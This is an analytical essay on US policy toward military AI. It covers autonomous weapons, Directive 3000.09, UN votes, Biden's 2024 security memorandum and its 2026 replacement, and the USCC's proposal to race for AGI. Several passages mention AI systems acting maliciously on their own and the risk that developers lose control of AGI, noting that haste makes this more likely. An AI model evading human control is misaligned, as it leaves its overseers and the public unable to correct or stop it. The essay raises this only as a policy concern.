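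The commissioners suggested an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the American and Soviet navies. They also suggested "automated escalation tripwires" that would stop machines from escalating a conflict without human approval. They recognised that pledges have limits, since a leader who trusts machines more than his officers might automate launch orders whatever his rivals did.

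Two further recommendations are in tension with the commission's case against a treaty. If Russia and China refused the nuclear pledge, the commission wanted an international pressure campaign against them, although it had argued that a ban on autonomous weapons would put no useful pressure on such states. It also asked the Pentagon and the Department of Energy to develop ways to verify future agreements. A weapon might, for example, keep tamper-proof records of its operation, which inspectors could check if they suspected a violation. If this worked, it would weaken the strongest of the three objections, so the rejection of a ban was partly a judgment about the technology of 2021.

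### Directive 3000.09

The commissioners relied on Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It requires designers to make sure the people using a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force. Senior officials must approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development begins and again before troops receive it. Engineers must retest a weapon after changes to how it operates.

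The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. The "appropriate" human judgment it requires can mean a decision about a single target, or a decision to switch on a system that then finds its own targets for hours. The commissioners liked this flexibility because the time available to decide varies widely between situations. The drawback is that two officers can both follow the directive while leaving very different amounts of decision-making to the machine.

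The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023 and kept the central phrase. The new version requires developers to follow the department's 2020 ethical principles for AI and sets up a working group to help officials with the reviews. It exempts some defensive weapons from senior review, such as those that protect a crewed ship from incoming missiles while an operator supervises. The Pentagon thus makes an exception where the speed argument is clearest and requires more scrutiny of other autonomous weapons.

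The directive is department policy, so a secretary can change it without a vote in Congress, but the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2024 requires him to tell the defence committees within 30 days. The directive's reviews also seem to be among the non-statutory requirements that Secretary Hegseth's monthly board can waive. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reported that Hegseth announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's AI and drone capabilities. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human accountability and judgment as the military adopts AI, but Congress had not passed either by late November.

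### What the critics answered

Human rights groups doubt that a flexible standard is enough. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch joined Amnesty International and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots in warning of unlawful killings, algorithmic bias and weaker accountability. They wanted governments to negotiate a binding treaty by a fixed deadline.

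On accountability, the commissioners replied that a commander is accountable for a weapon that correctly carries out her intent. Accountability is harder to assign when a drone mistakes a wedding for a convoy, because it has not carried out her intent and she may have had no reason to expect the mistake. For such cases, the commissioners told governments to design and test weapons properly and to have procedures that ensure someone is accountable. This should make accidents rarer, but it doesn't settle who is accountable for those that still happen.

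The critics also want something narrower than the ban the commissioners rejected. Stop Killer Robots proposes to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A ship's gun that shoots down missiles could remain legal under these rules, so the speed argument is a weak objection to them. Compliance would still be hard to verify, because software that recognises a truck could probably be retrained to recognise a person.

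Arms control writers worried most about escalation. In *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, Klare (2021) wrote that the commissioners' picture of AI deciding future conflicts had a Cold War character. He also reported that, at a November 2020 meeting, arms control experts warned the commission's representatives that relying on AI in battle could lead to unintended nuclear use. The experts asked for human control of nuclear decisions, tripwires, and talks with Russia and China. By Klare's account, the final report included all of these ideas in some form. The commissioners were willing to accept limits that would make an accidental war less likely, but not a ban that would take weapons away from the American military.

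### Pledges on human control since 2021

The United States adopted the commission's nuclear recommendation in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over that decision.

In 2021 the commissioners reported that Chinese participants in unofficial talks were reluctant to say that China would make such a commitment. The Lima statement shows that an American president could obtain one, but it does not show that China will keep it. The statement did not provide for inspections, and Russia was not a party to it.

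Presidents Trump and Xi appear to have gone further in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, two months after their governments announced a dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a vaguer Chinese account, in which Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

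### The United Nations votes and the 2026 talks

American diplomats became more hostile to multilateral rules over the same period. In November 2023 the United States voted in committee for the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. It passed by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Russia voted against it, and China abstained. The resolution's main purpose was to gather governments' views, so a country could support it and still oppose a treaty.

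By December 2025 the United States had joined Russia, Israel, North Korea, Belarus and Burundi in voting no. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions* records that that resolution passed by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, including China's. On the same day, the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. The American vote does not necessarily contradict the Lima statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolution covered many more systems, including some, such as early warning, where the 2021 commissioners had wanted AI to help. But the vote makes it harder for American officials to lead the pressure campaign that the commissioners had in mind.

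The General Assembly's disarmament committee voted again on 29 October 2026, on a call to negotiate rules for autonomous weapons. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* gives the result as 163 to 5 with 9 abstentions. The United States and Russia again voted against it, and China again abstained. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a researcher at the French Institute of International Relations, told the paper that China was being deliberately ambiguous, because it says it favours a binding instrument once conditions are ripe.

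These votes fit poorly with the prediction of empty commitments. A government that planned to sign a ban and ignore it would have little reason to oppose the ban in public, yet Russia has voted against every one of these resolutions. Perhaps Russia expects to lose something under a treaty, such as customers or diplomatic support. It may also prefer the CCW, where decisions require consensus, so it can block them. Russian diplomats said in 2023 that the General Assembly text would undermine work under that convention. China has made no commitment that anyone could test.

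On 4 September 2026 the CCW's expert group adopted by consensus a report with elements for a possible agreement, but did not settle whether the agreement would be binding. So disagreement over definitions had not stopped governments from drafting. Excélsior reported that in early October the United States proposed spending five years on a non-binding instrument, while the ICRC and campaigners wanted an agreement within one year.

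Governments met in Geneva from 16 November to decide the next step. Around 100 countries backed binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Early on 21 November, the conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The American government is therefore helping to prevent a binding treaty, so the lack of one is weaker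 evidence that rivals leave it no choice but to develop autonomous weapons.

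## The National Security Memorandum on AI, October 2024: keeping the lead, with limits on use

President Biden's National Security Memorandum of 24 October 2024 argues that the United States must keep its lead in AI. Its published text describes no attack, whereas the 2021 commission started from attacks, such as a missile or a drone swarm, and asked whether people could stop them unaided. Unlike the commission, Biden could order agencies to act on his argument. On the same day, his administration published rules on what national security agencies may not do with AI.

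### What the country would lose by moving slowly

Biden's memorandum refers to "strategic competitors", "foreign states" and "foreign actors", but does not mention China or Russia. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power* (2024), held the day before, however, officials warned that a failure to adopt AI could expose the country to strategic surprise by rivals such as China. They also said that the classified annex dealt mainly with threats from adversaries.

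Biden saw three ways the United States could lose its lead. Competitors might soon outspend American developers on research unless the government helped. They might steal the results, as they had stolen American science before, through research partnerships, investments, insiders and cyber espionage. Or the government might be too slow to use what American companies had already built. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, stressed this last danger in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, a speech he gave at the National Defense University on the day the memorandum was released. He compared it to having the best team and losing "because we didn't put it on the field" (Sullivan, 2024).

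These claims are weaker than a claim of defensive necessity, because Biden warned only of losing ground, which would leave the country worse off but not defenceless. He added that losing the American lead would erode human rights and democratic norms worldwide, which is a reason to want the lead but has little to do with national survival. This kind of argument supports doing more with AI but not doing whatever a rival does, which may be why Biden could combine it so easily with limits. Some readers paid more attention to the race than to the limits. The technology policy analyst Castro (2024), in *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, thought the memorandum showed that the administration took the threat of losing the global AI race seriously.

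Sullivan admitted that nobody knew how fast AI would improve. Some experts had told him that progress would continue exponentially, and others that it had reached a plateau or soon would. He wanted the government to be ready for both. Either forecast supports faster adoption. If progress slows, the advantage goes to whoever makes the best use of existing systems, and if it speeds up, an agency that takes two years to approve a model will always be using an obsolete one. The case for spending heavily to stay at the frontier depends much more on progress continuing exponentially.

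### How the argument became orders

Biden called the immigration of highly skilled AI workers a national security priority because much of the American AI industry depends on immigrants. He told the State, Defense and Homeland Security departments to use all their legal authority to attract them, and gave Sullivan 90 days to convene agencies to speed up visas for applicants working with sensitive technologies.

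Training large models takes many advanced chips and a lot of electricity. Biden gave the intelligence agencies and several departments 180 days to identify weak points in the AI supply chain and how foreign actors might disrupt it. He also told the White House chief of staff's office to coordinate work to speed up permits for AI infrastructure, including clean power plants, transmission lines and fibre-optic cables. Sullivan said the country might need to add tens or even hundreds of gigawatts of clean power within a few years (a large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt).

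The administration made tracking espionage against the American AI sector a "top-tier intelligence priority", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024). Agencies were to warn developers about threats to their networks and staff. The committee that reviews foreign investments was to consider whether a deal would expose training methods or other secrets of powerful models. The most valuable of these secrets are a model's weights, the numbers it learns during training. A thief who copies them can run the model without paying to train it.

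These measures are ordinary defences that protect the lead without making any model more capable. They also matter to the rest of the argument, because if a rival can steal the weights of the best American model, building a better one may help both countries.

To promote adoption, Biden gave the Pentagon and the intelligence director 30 days to set up a working group on buying AI. The group had 210 days to recommend how to change the purchasing rules to speed up contracts and let companies without experienced contracting teams compete. Sullivan wanted agencies to start using the most advanced systems soon after companies developed them. The memorandum provided no money for any of this. Sullivan complained that federal funding for non-defence research had fallen that year, while China was raising its science and technology budget by 10% a year.

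### Why Sullivan thought rules would speed adoption

Biden and Sullivan claimed that safety would help agencies move faster, although governments often treat it as requiring delay. In the memorandum, Biden called testing essential to preserving American leadership in AI. Sullivan conceded that the idea was a little counterintuitive, but explained that "uncertainty breeds caution".

His claim involves two kinds of uncertainty. The first is about what the rules allow. If an analyst wants to use a language model to translate intercepted calls and nobody has written down what is permitted, the agency's lawyer can avoid trouble by refusing. A list of forbidden uses makes it easier to approve everything else. On the White House press call, an official said that unclear law and policy had led to less experimentation and adoption. The second uncertainty is about whether the system works. A commander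 who has seen good test results is more likely to rely on a model than one who has seen only the company's advertising.

Sullivan's historical example was the railways, where he said safety standards had enabled trains to run faster. Better brakes do allow higher speeds when stopping distance is what limits the train. Similarly, rules on AI help when doubt is limiting adoption, but clearer rules will not speed up an agency that is waiting for computers, security approvals or a contract. Rules also take time to follow, from a minute for an official to read a ban to what might be months for her to complete a long checklist.

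Sullivan gave no figures on how long agencies had been waiting or why. His claim is plausible for simple prohibitions and for tests an agency would need anyway, but it is much less certain for the rest of the rules.

The argument about speed also cannot justify all of the rules. Adopting AI faster is not a reason to ban the tracking of lawful protesters, for example. For rules like this, both the administration and Sullivan relied on values. Sullivan said that rivals were "unlikely to be bound by the same principles", but he concluded that the United States had to deploy AI faster, and did not suggest dropping the principles. If a safeguard turned out to slow an agency down, values would be the only reason to keep it, because the argument about speed would then favor removing it.

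### The limits, and whether a rival's conduct could lift them

Biden made the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute the main government contact for AI developers. It had 180 days to seek tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests were to check whether a model could help with cyber attacks or biological and chemical weapons, carry out malicious behaviour autonomously, or automate the development of other models that could do these things. The National Security Agency and the Energy Department were to run classified tests of cyber and nuclear risks.

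If the institute found that a model could seriously harm the public, it was to tell the developer and recommend fixes, but it could not stop a release. The testing was voluntary, so a company that feared a Chinese competitor could decline it.

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) set stricter rules for the government's own use of AI. It lists nine prohibited uses. Agencies may not use AI to track people solely because they exercise their constitutional rights, to infer someone's religion or sexual orientation from biometric data alone, or to make the final decision on an asylum claim. Some of the prohibitions are conditional. For example, an agency may use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike if trained staff oversee the estimates and the agency has tested the system rigorously.

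The last prohibition concerns nuclear weapons. Agencies may not remove a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using them. This turned the promise in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review into an instruction to agencies. If a rival deployed faster missiles, a president would have less time to decide, and someone might cite speed to argue for automation. The rule makes no exception for that case, but it does not specify how much the person in the loop must do. Giving an officer one minute to confirm a computer's warning would satisfy the wording, even if she had no way to check it.

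The second list covers seven "high-impact" uses, which agencies may pursue if they follow twelve minimum practices. The uses include classifying someone as a suspected terrorist and deploying malicious software that lets AI rewrite code without human oversight or spread by itself. The practices include realistic testing, operator training, and measures against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. An agency must also show that AI suits the task better than the alternatives, and should not use it unless the benefits meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks. Biden asked agencies to make, for each system, the comparison that step 3 of the argument from threats requires, but he did not publish one for the national policy.

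An agency's chief AI officer could waive a minimum practice for up to a year, and renew the waiver, if following the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety. The officer could also waive a practice if following it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations" or cause exceptionally grave damage to national security.

A rival's conduct could count under the second ground. Suppose an intelligence agency wanted to use a new model to find foreign agents, but realistic testing would take four months. News that a rival was about to move its agents might justify a waiver. The officer would have to give written reasons specific to the system and its context, so a general remark that China was moving fast should not be enough. She would also have to inform her department head and the president's national security adviser within three days. The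 public would learn only the number of waivers.

| Limit | Who could lift it | Could a rival's conduct be a reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing of frontier models | The developer, by declining | Yes, since a company needs no reason |
| Nine prohibited uses, including the nuclear rule | The president, or senior officials revising the framework | Not under any exception in the text |
| Practices for high-impact uses | The agency's chief AI officer, by waiver | Yes, if the practice would impede critical operations or gravely damage national security |
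| Rules for autonomous weapons | The Pentagon, under Directive 3000.09 | Yes, since the directive allows waivers for urgent military need |

The two documents regulated high-impact uses of AI without banning them, but the nuclear rule and several others were bans that no chief AI officer could waive. Breaking Defense (2024) concluded that the documents regulated sensitive uses and did not ban them, which is correct only for the high-impact uses.

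### What the texts contain about autonomous systems and AGI

In the memorandum, Biden demanded advanced AI but not autonomous AI. It mentions autonomy only as a danger to test for and in the title of a diplomatic declaration, and it never uses the phrase "autonomous weapon". The framework's one sentence on such weapons leaves them to Directive 3000.09. It does allow for autonomous cyber operations, through the entry on malicious software, but treats them as dangerous enough to need safeguards.

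A reporter on the White House press call asked whether the United States would consider a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Without answering yes or no, the officials pointed to the directive and to the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of principles that 56 countries had endorsed. Biden did not make the argument against a treaty either. He ordered a strategy for promoting international norms on AI, including guidance on engaging with competitors, and Sullivan defended talking to China about AI risks.

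Neither "AGI" nor "artificial general intelligence" appears in the memorandum. Biden expected that AI might "continue to become more powerful and general-purpose", but he did not predict a moment when one country would win. He came closest when he ordered tests of whether models could automate the development of other dangerous models. He listed that ability among the risks, although people who argue for reaching AGI first would treat it as a prize.

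### Civil liberties objections

On the press call, Patrick Tucker of Defense One asked officials about a new paper from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. The paper warned that commercial AI models make things up and raise too many false alarms for national security work. It also warned that developers train some models on personal data from brokers, and that Americans are especially exposed because so much of their data is for sale.

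The officials answered that agencies must accredit a system before using it, that pilot projects would show which tasks suited it, and that they would keep updating the framework. This is a reasonable reply about errors, provided agencies abandon the systems that fail. The reply about data was weaker. They described efforts to keep foreign adversaries from buying Americans' data, but those efforts would not stop an American company from training a model on it or an American agency from using that model. Biden did tell the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to review their policies on such models, but he left the outcome to them.

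Some prohibitions in the White House framework forbid only what was already illegal, such as using AI to "unlawfully suppress" free speech. The framework gives nobody a right to sue, so a person whom an AI system wrongly labelled a terrorist could not rely on the framework in court. Officials inside the same agencies would do most of the oversight, and their reports might be partly classified. Defenders could reply that secrecy makes internal rules more important, and that some of the bans, such as the one on inferring religion from biometrics, seem to go beyond existing law. The framework also told agencies to update their protections for whistleblowers.

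### Did the memorandum slow adoption?

President Trump's administration made the opposite complaint. Trump wrote in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) that earlier administrations had slowed AI adoption with "undue bureaucracy" and encouraged dangerous dependence on single vendors. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) accused Biden's memorandum in particular of burdening adoption with "ideological mandates".

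Some of this is plausible. Twelve practices are a lot of work for a small office, and an official who fears breaking one may decide not to use AI at all. The rules would then cause the caution Sullivan wanted to prevent.

But it is hard to blame the framework for delays under Biden, because agencies had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to start following the minimum practices, and by then Trump had been president for three months. Trump's officials could also waive any practice that seriously obstructed their work. The charge about vendors is hard to reconcile with Biden's order to open contracts to less experienced companies, although that order may not have increased competition. Neither side published evidence on how long agencies took to adopt AI with and without the rules, so it remains unclear whether the rules sped up adoption or slowed it.

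### Rescinded and replaced in June 2026

Biden's memorandum is no longer in force, but it outlasted his presidency by more than sixteen months. Trump rescinded the executive order behind it in January 2025 and, according to Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), told officials to end Biden's measures regulating advanced AI. The memorandum itself formally remained in place. In April 2025 the White House budget office (OMB) replaced the framework's counterpart for civilian agencies. The new version still required risk management for high-impact AI and a chief AI officer in each agency, according to AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025).

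On 5 June 2026 Trump signed NSPM-11, which "rescinds and replaces" Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance". It does not name the framework, but "associated guidance" almost certainly includes it, since officials wrote the framework to carry out Biden's memorandum. Trump gave agencies 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a new policy on governing AI in national security systems, an updated Directive 3000.09 and a classified annex.

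Trump started from nearly the same premise as Sullivan, writing that competitors were deploying AI and autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". Sullivan had used the rivals' lack of scruple as a reason to move faster within the rules, while Trump used it, along with the complaint about bureaucracy, as a reason to replace the rules. Biden's prohibitions had no exception for what a rival might do, but a new president could still cite rivals as a reason to remove all of the prohibitions.

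Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* argued that Trump paid "lip service" to constitutional rights while telling agencies little about how to protect them. Klare saw the memorandum and an executive order on AI security from the same week as a turn toward more caution, after a period in which the administration had placed relatively few restrictions on companies.

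Each of these readings is partly right. Trump still required that AI be reliable and controllable, ordered common testing methods, and wanted the new governance policy to resemble the civilian one, so much of Biden's risk management could return under another name. But the public list of forbidden uses disappeared at once. By Sullivan's reasoning, losing it could slow agencies down, because the analyst's lawyer has less to go on with a general instruction to respect the Constitution than with a list.

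Removing the list also removed the nuclear rule. The published text of NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons, though the new policy or the classified annex could restore the rule. The United States and China jointly affirmed a principle in the Lima statement of November 2024, but the statement does not replace the rule because it gave American agencies no instructions.

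## The US-China Commission, November 2024: a Manhattan Project for AGI

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, asked for a national race to build AGI less than four weeks after President Biden issued a memorandum that never mentioned it. For its 2024 report, the commission held six public hearings, heard 59 expert witnesses and visited Taiwan and Japan. The report covered AI in one of its ten chapters, along with quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries.

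### What the commissioners asked Congress to do

The AGI proposal is only a few lines long. In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, the third chapter of the report, the USCC asked Congress to "establish and fund" a "Manhattan Project-like program" devoted to "racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. It defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and added that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task".

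The commission asked Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the money to pay for them. Congress usually funds agencies one year at a time, so a company deciding whether to build an expensive data centre cannot be sure the government will still be a customer when it opens. A multiyear contract reduces that risk. The commission also asked Congress to direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX" priority rating to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem".

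The commissioners did not specify a budget, a deadline or who would be in charge. When Axios asked in February 2025 what the project would involve, Commissioner Michael Kuiken said it would have to use contracts with AI companies, and that the commissioners had "sort of left that to the executive branch". He pointed out that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also relied on contracts with industry.

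He was right about the contracts. DuPont, for example, built and ran the reactors that made plutonium for the bomb. But the army directed the Manhattan Project, and the government owned the plants and the weapons. The commissioners did not say whether the government would own the AGI, buy access to it or just pay companies to build it sooner. In the last case, a private company would end up with the most powerful technology in the world.

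### What a DX rating does to an order book

The Defense Priorities and Allocations System lets the government put its orders ahead of a supplier's other orders. It has two ratings. An order rated DO comes before ordinary commercial orders, and an order rated DX comes before both. A supplier must normally accept a rated order and may not charge more for it than for a comparable commercial one. It must also use the same rating when it buys the parts it needs, which extends the priority down the supply chain.

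Suppose a chipmaker can deliver 10,000 AI chips in June and has received three orders for that month, in the order shown here:

| Customer | Chips ordered | Delivered in June without ratings | Delivered in June with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company (no rating) | 8,000 | 8,000 | 3,000 |
| Army (DO) | 3,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| AGI project (DX) | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 |

The cloud company ordered first but still has to wait for 5,000 of its chips. If the company is an AI developer outside the project, the government has slowed one American developer to speed up another.

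Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later helped draft the AI Action Plan, wrote in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that the rating could put the government first in line for chips, existing computing capacity, and even industrial transformers, though it does not let the government seize private property. He thought this priority came close to "command-and-control powers" over whatever the project needed.

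A DX rating changes who gets the chips but does not increase the supply. It also becomes less useful if too many orders carry it, since suppliers must then choose between DX orders by delivery date. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that energy infrastructure was a significant bottleneck for training large models. A DX order could get an electrical transformer delivered early, but it would not speed up a data centre's permit.

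### Why being first was supposed to matter

The commissioners never set out their case for the project in one place. Pieced together from the chapter and their interviews, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A country that is first to exploit a major new technology can shift the balance of power in its favour.
2. AGI is a technology of this kind, so whoever builds it first gains a large and lasting advantage.
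3. China is racing to build AGI, or could be doing so without the United States finding out in time.
4. A government programme would get the United States there sooner than companies would by themselves.

Helberg gave the first premise to Reuters, saying that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change "can often cause shifts in the global balance of power" (Martina and Tong, 2024, *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*). This is historically plausible, although "often" allows for many exceptions.

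The second premise needs more support than it got. Kuiken told Axios that AGI seemed to be where everyone was heading and that it was critical for the United States to be "the first mover", but he did not explain what would stop a second mover from catching up. The chapter does contain one good example of a first-mover advantage. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, began developing software called CUDA in 2004 to help programmers use its chips. As more people bought the chips, more programmers learned CUDA, which gave them more reason to buy Nvidia's chips again. Huawei, its main Chinese competitor, has its own version but is behind. Huawei claimed 1.8 million developers in 2023, twice as many as a year earlier, compared with four million for CUDA. Programmers in China have also complained of bugs in Huawei's software.

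But this is an advantage in selling chips, and it took many years to build. Other examples in the chapter suggest that followers can do well. After the United States cut Huawei off from the licensed version of Google's Android in 2019, the company developed an operating system that now runs on more than 900 million devices. The commissioners reported that Chinese AI companies had built on openly released American models, which anyone can download and adapt. A later American breakthrough might spread in the same way, or through theft, but their AGI proposal includes no measures against either.

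The fourth premise got no support. According to the chapter, American multinationals in high-tech industries spent $529 billion on research and development in 2021, while Chinese companies spent $154 billion. Several of the biggest American AI developers were already trying to build AGI. A government programme might still have helped them with electricity, security or chips, but someone needed to show that a lack of these was holding the developers back and that a wartime project was the way to provide them.

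Helberg had made a different argument nine months earlier, when he co-chaired a hearing on technology. The transcript, USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), records him saying that "parity means the West is losing". He reasoned that China has four times as many people as the United States, so if it reached the same level of technology and productivity, it could have four times the GDP and maybe four times the military.

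This is the lead argument, and it sets a very demanding standard. To keep its economy larger than China's, the United States would have to produce more than four times as much per person indefinitely, because China has four times as many people. AGI would help only if China could not get it for a long time. If China caught up after two years, Helberg's arithmetic would apply again.

### How far ahead the United States was

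The commissioners' own findings do not describe a country that is losing. They wrote that the United States led the world in AI models, in total computing power and, together with like-minded countries, in advanced chips. China was having "mixed success". The evidence in the chapter for the lead, and for how fast it might be shrinking, includes the following:

| Part of AI | Signs of an American lead | Signs that China was catching up |
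|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Chinese makers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips | State-led investment in chips had passed $150 billion since 2014 |
| Computing power | Three American companies held 67% of the world cloud market, and the three largest Chinese ones about 8% | China aimed to increase its total computing power by half between 2023 and 2025 |
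| Models | Industry insiders thought that Chinese companies trailed by at least a year, and the chairman of Alibaba said two | By some measures, two Chinese models had roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4 by June 2024 |
| Top 2% of researchers | In 2022, 57% worked in the United States and 12% in China | In 2019, 65% had worked in the United States and under 3% in China |

China's own rules also handicapped its AI companies. Before releasing a chatbot, a company had to test it on 20,000 to 70,000 questions and submit a list of 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the chatbot would refuse to answer. About half of the questions on that list concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

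The commission's findings make the comparison with the Manhattan Project a strange one. The scientists who urged President Roosevelt to investigate an atomic bomb feared that Germany was ahead of them, whereas the commissioners thought that American companies were ahead and trying hard to stay there. A government might still reasonably act before its lead disappears, and the figures for researchers show how quickly a lead can shrink.

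OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so Chinese developers took about 15 months to match it, if the favourable measures are right. If they took as long to match American AGI, the United States would have about 15 months to turn being first into a permanent advantage.

### The missing evidence of a Chinese race

"China is racing towards AGI," Helberg told Reuters on the day the report came out. The journalist Garrison Lovely looked for evidence of this. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published in Obsolete, he wrote that the 793-page report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always when recommending that the United States race to build it. Helberg did not reply to his request for comment.

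Lovely was right about the chapter on emerging technologies, where the evidence ought to be. Its roughly 25 pages on AI cover chips, cloud computing, chatbots, data, military contracts, propaganda and humanoid robots. The term AGI appears in the recommendation but not in that discussion. Ball noticed this too, and thought the proposal read like an insertion, perhaps a trial balloon, partly because its prose did not match the rest. One of his examples was the phrase "usurp the sharpest human minds", although the copies on the commission's website have "surpass".

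The military evidence in the chapter concerns much narrower systems than AGI. The commissioners cited a study of almost 2,000 Chinese military contracts from 2020, of which 119 were directly related to AI. Of these, 38% were for autonomous vehicles, 17% for intelligence and surveillance, and only 4% for command and control. The commissioners warned that the data was dated and came from before ChatGPT. It therefore cannot show whether the Chinese military later changed direction.

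Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security was the main witness on Chinese military AI at the February hearing. He testified that China had ambitious plans and was experimenting widely, but that there was little public information about the Chinese military fielding AI at scale. The military's drones still relied heavily on human operators. He expected most changes in the near and medium term to be "incremental and narrow", although some later ones could be revolutionary.

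Helberg also asked about efforts by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to build a rival to OpenAI's models. Another witness, Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga of the RAND Corporation, had no specific information. Stokes added he thought every big technology company in the world was working on such models because it saw a market for them.

That answer suggests a better argument than the one Helberg gave Reuters. A company that copies OpenAI's products is following much of OpenAI's path, whatever it calls its goal, and a few Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, have said they want to build AGI. But the commissioners did not make this argument in the report, and companies' ambitions do not amount to a national programme. The commissioners did describe the Chinese government's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, which Lovely distinguished from deliberately trying to build AGI. He compared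 the claim of a race to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians greatly overestimated the Soviet arsenal.

The classified briefings may have contained something more. If they did, the commissioners could have said so without giving details, as officials often do.

### A finish line that is hard to find

Lovely also objected that the definition of AGI combines two different standards, being "as good as" people at everything and beating the best person at every task. An AI that writes contracts as well as an ordinary lawyer might meet the first standard in that field, but to meet the second it would have to be better than the best lawyer, chemist, general and poet alive.

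A vague definition of AGI matters more in a race than in a research programme. Congress would need to know when to stop paying and when to end the DX ratings, and American officials would need to know whether China had won. If the definition were vague, an official who wanted the programme to continue could always point to some task that the best human still did better. The Manhattan Project did not have this problem because its scientists could test whether the bomb exploded.

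### Whether anyone could control it

The recommendation does not mention safety, testing or control, although elsewhere in the report the commissioners asked for an investigation into safety testing for consumer products and medical devices imported from China.

Axios asked the commissioners about the risk of people losing control of AGI. Kuiken replied that he would rather the United States government had the technology than China's, and would "take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week". He added that there were "definitely risks along the way", which the country would have to confront. Randall Schriver, the vice chair, was not worried about the Trump administration's reluctance to regulate. He thought officials were not "completely allergic" to rules and was more concerned about complacency while China surged ahead.

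Kuiken was asked whether anyone could control AGI but answered by saying who should control it. If the developers lose control of the system, their being American does little to reduce the danger. Rushing may also make losing control more likely, because it leaves less time for testing.

The commissioners needed to weigh a better chance of building AGI first against a greater risk of losing control of it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without a national project the United States has a 70% chance of building AGI first and, if it does, a 10% chance of losing control of it. The chance that it builds AGI first and keeps control is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%. If the project raised the chance of being first to 90% but, through haste, raised the risk of losing control to 30%, the chance of doing both would be 0.9 × 0.7, which is still 63%. If that risk rose above 30%, the project would leave the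 United States worse off than having no project.

This calculation assumes, in the project's favour, that a Chinese victory would be as bad as an AGI that nobody controls. Someone who thinks haste adds almost no risk will still favour racing, but how much risk haste adds is an engineering question, which a preference for democracy does not settle.

### Diplomacy and export controls

The commissioners did not compare the project with any alternative, though they briefly discussed China's record on AI diplomacy. China had attended the British AI safety summit in November 2023 and met American officials in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. But it had not joined an American-led declaration on military AI, and its officials had not publicly answered a call to keep nuclear weapons under human control. The commissioners concluded that China had shown little willingness to make firm commitments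 on military uses of AI.

The commissioners ended their research on 11 October, five weeks before Biden and Xi made the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. That promise was narrow, but the commissioners had noted the absence of commitments like it.

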